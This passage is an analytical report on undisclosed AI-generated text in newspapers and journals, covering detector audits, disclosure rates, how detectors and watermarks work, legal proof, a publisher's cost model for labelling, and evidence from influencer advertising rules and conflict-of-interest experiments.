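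Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles for AI use at newspapers that print more than 100,000 copies, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. The gap is uncertain because the larger group had only 24 newspapers, and the researchers had circulation figures, mostly from around 2019, for only half of all the papers. When they gave each newspaper equal weight, the averages were 5.0% for large papers and 8.5% for small ones, and one of their two statistical tests found no reliable difference. A minority of small papers use a great deal of AI and pull up the average, while many others use almost none. One outlet, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles attributed to invented reporters.

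The large papers seemed less careful with opinion pieces than with news. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, but only 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Pangram flagged almost nothing by several veteran columnists, so a regular commentator like Casdorff would have been unusual among the flagged writers.

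To find out how often newspapers disclosed AI use, the researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had classed as fully AI-generated, each from a different newspaper. Five contained a disclosure. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which would still be low. Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI and two prohibited its use.

The researchers also looked at earlier articles by ten reporters whose work Pangram had flagged several times. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT's release and about 40% of those from 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none answered the researchers' emails.

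The July 2026 version of the audit adds a finding that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims. That gives readers a reason to be more cautious about AI text in newspapers.

Two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the technical report on the Pangram detector, and Spero is the company's chief executive. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from the news that undisclosed AI is common. The researchers published links to the articles so that others could repeat the work, and they tested 1,000 articles with a competing detector, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram had classified as AI-generated. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two products treat mixed text. Even so, a newspaper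 accused because one detector flagged an article would have a fair chance of finding another that didn't flag it.

### Declared and detected use in scientific journals

Scientific journals are a better test of disclosure rules than the newspapers in the hand check, because most journals have such a rule and most of those newspapers had not published one. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always a requirement to disclose it. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI writing help.

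The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimated that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They made this estimate by comparing the vocabulary of large groups of papers, so they could not identify which papers had used AI. They also could not distinguish paragraphs written by a chatbot from grammar corrections, which some journals may not expect authors to report.

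The search also covered only the methods and acknowledgments sections. Some journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter or an online form, which readers don't see. The count of 76 papers is therefore a reasonable measure of the disclosures available to readers, but it misses those made only to editors.

AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. This is weak evidence that the policies failed, since almost all of them allow AI help with writing and only ask authors to report it. The disclosures are stronger evidence, because two-thirds of the papers with one came from journals with a policy, roughly the share expected if the policies had made no difference. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy.

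Authors seem more willing to disclose AI use to a publisher than to readers. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, studied submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, which requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, and fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. In the first half of 2025, Pangram flagged 36% of abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions, a ratio of about four to one. This isn't directly comparable with He and Bu's ratio of forty to one, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the audience affects whether authors disclose.

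*Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that fear of stigma is blamed for the low disclosure rate. He and Bu also suggest that many authors do not know the rules or cannot tell how much AI use requires a disclosure. Glynn, a critic of the study whom Bradford quotes in The Scientist, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because the term has no clear limit. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting and overlook how hard it is to write and how much authors worry about how it makes them look.

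### How detectors and watermarks work

A typical detector is a language model trained on many human-written and machine-written texts. It learns which word combinations and sentence patterns are more common in each. The detector Pangram divides a document into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines the results into a score and a category. Because it depends on statistical patterns, it needs a fair amount of text. Russell and colleagues used it on quotations only if they were longer than 50 words.

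Detectors sometimes miss AI text, especially if someone has rewritten it, and sometimes flag text that a person wrote. He and Bu warn that these false flags are more likely with formulaic technical prose and with the English of non-native speakers. Even a detector with a low average error rate may repeatedly flag a writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

A watermark would avoid some of this guesswork. A model usually has several suitable choices for the next word, and a watermarking system makes it favour some of them according to a secret pattern. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the key can count how often it occurs and calculate whether chance could explain it. AI suppliers could use such watermarks as the machine-readable marks that the EU's AI Act requires.

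Text watermarks are fragile, however. A second model can paraphrase or translate the article and destroy most of the pattern. A short factual report, such as a football result, gives the model few choices of wording, which leaves little room for a pattern. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn the watermark off. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text. A watermark shows that a model produced some of the wording, but not whether a reporter supplied the facts or an editor checked them.

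### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles. The probability that a flagged article is AI-written also depends on how common AI text is, so an editor can't conclude from the 1% false positive rate alone that the probability is 99%.

If 9% of articles are AI-written, a batch of 10,000 contains 900 of them. The detector catches 855 and wrongly flags 91 of the 9,100 human articles, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 1.7% are AI-written, the same detector catches about 162 and wrongly flags about 98. Only 62% of its flags are then right, because there are far fewer AI articles to find.

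Pangram's makers report a false positive rate of 0.001% on news, or one article in 100,000. At that rate, almost every flag would be right, even at the large newspapers. The audit allows a rough check of that figure. Pangram flagged about 0.1% of the three national papers' opinion pieces from late 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. If all those flags were mistakes, the false positive rate on such articles was about 0.1%, a hundred times the company's figure. Some may have been correct, because a few writers already had access to other models, so 0.1% is a cautious assumption.

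| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 9% of articles are AI-written | Flags that are right if 1.7% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 90% | 62% |
| 0.1% (cautious reading of the 2022 articles) | 98.9% | 94% |
| 0.001% (the company's figure) | 99.99% | 99.9% |

All three rows assume that the detector catches 95% of AI text. Even at the middle row's false-alarm rate, only about one in 100 of the audit's flags would be wrong, which supports its main finding. That rate is less reassuring for an individual at a large newspaper, where about one flag in 17 would be wrong.

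### What would satisfy a court

New York's attorney general would probably have to show only that a breach was more likely than not. A flag that is right 62% of the time appears to meet that standard, but that rate covers all flagged articles at large newspapers and isn't specific to the one in court. Judges are generally reluctant to hold someone liable on such a statistic alone. New York's courts also admit a scientific technique only if experts in the field generally accept it, and a publisher could point to the 108 articles on which GPTZero contradicted Pangram.

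Even a reliable flag from an AI detector would not settle the main legal questions. In New York, the state would have to show that AI had "substantially" composed the text, and the publisher could respond that a person had contributed enough for it to qualify for copyright. In the EU, the dispute would often be about whether an editor had checked the article, which no detector can measure. A flag is more useful as a reason to ask for other evidence than as proof.

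Drafts are the easiest evidence for an honest writer to produce. A document's version history can show an article growing over two days, with false starts and corrections, or 900 words being pasted in at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, since the writer may have pasted from another document or slowly retyped a chatbot's answer. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's relationship with her agent ended even though she had eleven drafts, but a court would have to explain why it preferred a detector's score to them.

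Chatbot logs are usually better evidence of how much the machine contributed, because they contain both the request and the answer. A court could compare the answer with the published article, and check the request to see whether the reporter had supplied three pages of notes or one sentence. But a writer can use a private account and delete the conversation, and a log may name confidential sources. A missing log also proves little unless the newspaper requires one for every article. That is a good reason for the audit's proposal that reporters record their AI use as they work.

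Witnesses can supply details that documents lack. An editor may remember which facts she corrected, and a colleague may have watched the writer paste in the text. Casdorff's admission was more conclusive than any detector result could have been. But a freelancer working alone has no colleagues to testify, and a dismissed employee may have a grudge. Payment records have helped reveal many hidden sponsors, but they rarely help here because a chatbot subscription does not show what the subscriber wrote with it.

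### The publisher's choice

A simple model shows how these difficulties affect a publisher that has used AI and owes readers a label. Let p be the chance of being caught, F the fine, R the loss from damage to its reputation, and c the cost of labelling. This last cost includes the work of writing the label and any readers it drives away. A publisher that cares only about money will hide its AI use if

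p(F + R) < c

New York's bill sets a fine of $1,000 for a first offence. If labelling an article costs $50 and exposure would not hurt the publisher's reputation, hiding the use of AI saves money on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%. If exposure would also lose the publisher $4,000 in cancelled subscriptions, the threshold falls to 1%. The $50 and $4,000 figures are invented, but they show why a small fine deters very little when proof is difficult.

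In the model, being caught is a single event, but a fine requires proof, while a scandal may need only a plausible accusation. Hachette cancelled "Shy Girl" without a court ruling. Suppose a newspaper has a 20% chance of public exposure but only a 2% chance of a fine. The expected fine is $20. If exposure costs the newspaper $400 in lost business, the expected damage to its reputation adds $80, which makes labelling, at $50, the cheaper option. The risk of exposure by a journalist with a detector may therefore deter a publisher with a reputation to lose more than the risk of a fine from the attorney general. An anonymous website has much less to lose from either.

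The person who knows about the AI may be a freelancer, whose costs are different. If a newspaper bans AI and pays $500 for an article, a writer who admits using it loses the $500. If being caught would also cost $500, staying silent is always the better bet, because the writer might not be caught. A newspaper that wants honest answers has to ensure that writers lose less by admitting AI use than by being caught, for example by editing a declared AI draft instead of rejecting it.

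Under EU rules, publishers can also have someone review the text instead of labelling it. If checking an article takes half an hour of an editor's time at €40 an hour, review costs €20, less than the €50 cost of a label. If exposure would cost a combined €1,000, hiding AI use is then cheaper than review only when the chance of being caught is below 2%, instead of 5%. An article that needs two hours of checking would cost €80 to review, so labelling it would be cheaper. The more readers dislike labels, the more attractive review becomes, so the trust penalty could indirectly lead to better-checked articles.

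This works only if the review is real. A publisher could save most of the €20 by doing a two-minute check instead, and that would be hard to expose. Larger European fines help if authorities are willing to impose them, but a high maximum has little effect on a publisher that expects never to be caught. In New York, where a reviewed text would still need a label, a publisher would compare the cost of labelling with the cost of rewriting the text until it qualified for copyright.

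### What happened when Germany enforced its influencer rules

If the model is right, stricter enforcement should produce more labels. In October 2016 Germany's media authorities announced that existing advertising rules applied to social media, and in 2017 courts began fining influencers. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) compared German influencers on Instagram with similar ones in Spain, where there had been no such change.

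The model passes this first test. About 5% of German posts had carried a disclosure, and Ershov and Mitchell estimate in their 2021 working version that enforcement raised that share by 9 percentage points. Disclosure also increased in the United States when the FTC sent notices to influencers, both among those who received one and among others who did not.

But sponsored content in Germany rose by 12%, and posts without a disclosure became more likely to be hidden advertisements. The simple model could not have predicted the increase, because it assumes a fixed amount of sponsored content. Ershov and Mitchell's explanation is that once some advertisements have labels, followers trust unlabelled posts more, so hiding an advertisement becomes more profitable. Likes for hidden advertisements did rise relative to likes for ordinary posts. Mitchell offers another possibility in Rotman Insights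 Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*. Each advertisement attracted less engagement after the change, so advertisers may have needed more of them.

Like the newspaper audit, this result depends on software. The researchers could not see who had been paid, so they trained programs to recognise posts worded like disclosed advertisements. Most of the programs were worse at recognising German advertisements from before the change, which could have created a false increase. One program performed equally well in both periods and also showed an increase in sponsored posts, including undisclosed ones, so the increase is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

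AI labels could have the same side effect, although Altay and Gilardi did not detect it with headlines. The incentives also differ, because an influencer earns money from each sponsored post, while a newspaper mainly saves money by using AI.

Weak enforcement is probably the more common problem. Ershov, He and Seiler estimated in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* that 96% of influencer posts on Twitter carried no disclosure, and that the share fell only slightly as enforcement became stricter. Mitchell proposes letting companies choose whether to join a disclosure scheme. Established brands would join to protect their reputations, and the rest would declare that they did not follow the scheme's standards. Nobody has tested this proposal, although the EU's voluntary Code of Practice resembles the opt-in part.

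### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Another assumption in the model is that labelling a text doesn't change how a publisher behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make people behave worse. In their experiment, described more fully in Cain's dissertation of the same title, students guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close sent them suggestions. Guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

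The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with this conflict of interest suggested $20.16 when the guessers did not know about it and $24.16 when they did. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain and colleagues think some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, while others felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

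One weakness of the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the true value. A second experiment used house prices, which people judged more accurately. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of about $236,000 when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was, compared with about $204,000 from advisers who had no conflict.

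Newspaper editors might react similarly to an AI label, feeling that readers had received fair warning and checking labelled articles less carefully. No experiment has tested this in newsrooms, and a newspaper doesn't normally profit from its readers' mistakes as the advisers did. The risk would be greater under New York's bill than under the EU's rule, which rewards publishers for checking.

Disclosure worked much better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers chose between a payment that rewarded accurate advice and one that rewarded misleading advice. The share who chose the payment for misleading advice was 63% when the choice stayed secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. In a repeat with different participants, the figures were 39% and 16%. Those who refused that payment earned less on average, and most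 gave ethical reasons for refusing. A model based only on money therefore underestimates how many people will give up money to avoid having a conflict to disclose.

Publishers can usually avoid AI or review what it writes, so this experiment is closer to their situation than the coin jars are. A duty to label could lead some of them to use less AI, as the unions behind New York's bill hope. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that experiments favourable to disclosure often make deception unrealistically obvious. An editor deciding whether a half-rewritten draft needs a label faces a much less clear choice than Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did.

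### Labelling to be safe

Publishers can also label too much when they are unsure what the law requires. If a publisher thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would require a label on a text, and expects to be caught and fined $1,000 for omitting a required label, the expected cost of leaving it off is $100. If labeling costs $50, the publisher saves money by adding the label, even though it believes the label is probably unnecessary.

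German influencers had good reason to think this way. In 2018 a Berlin court held that even posts without a direct link to a brand could need an advertising label. Another court ruled that every post by anyone who had ever used their account commercially needed one, until a higher court overruled it. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) reports that the early confusion encouraged "pragmatic disclosure approaches".

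That is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many influencers labelled unpaid posts. Ershov and Mitchell did not try to measure this because the industry hardly discussed it. The R Street Institute's prediction that many New York newsrooms would label everything is therefore still a guess. If newsrooms did label everything, readers could no longer use the label to tell a chatbot's draft from a reporter's story in which AI had only corrected the punctuation.
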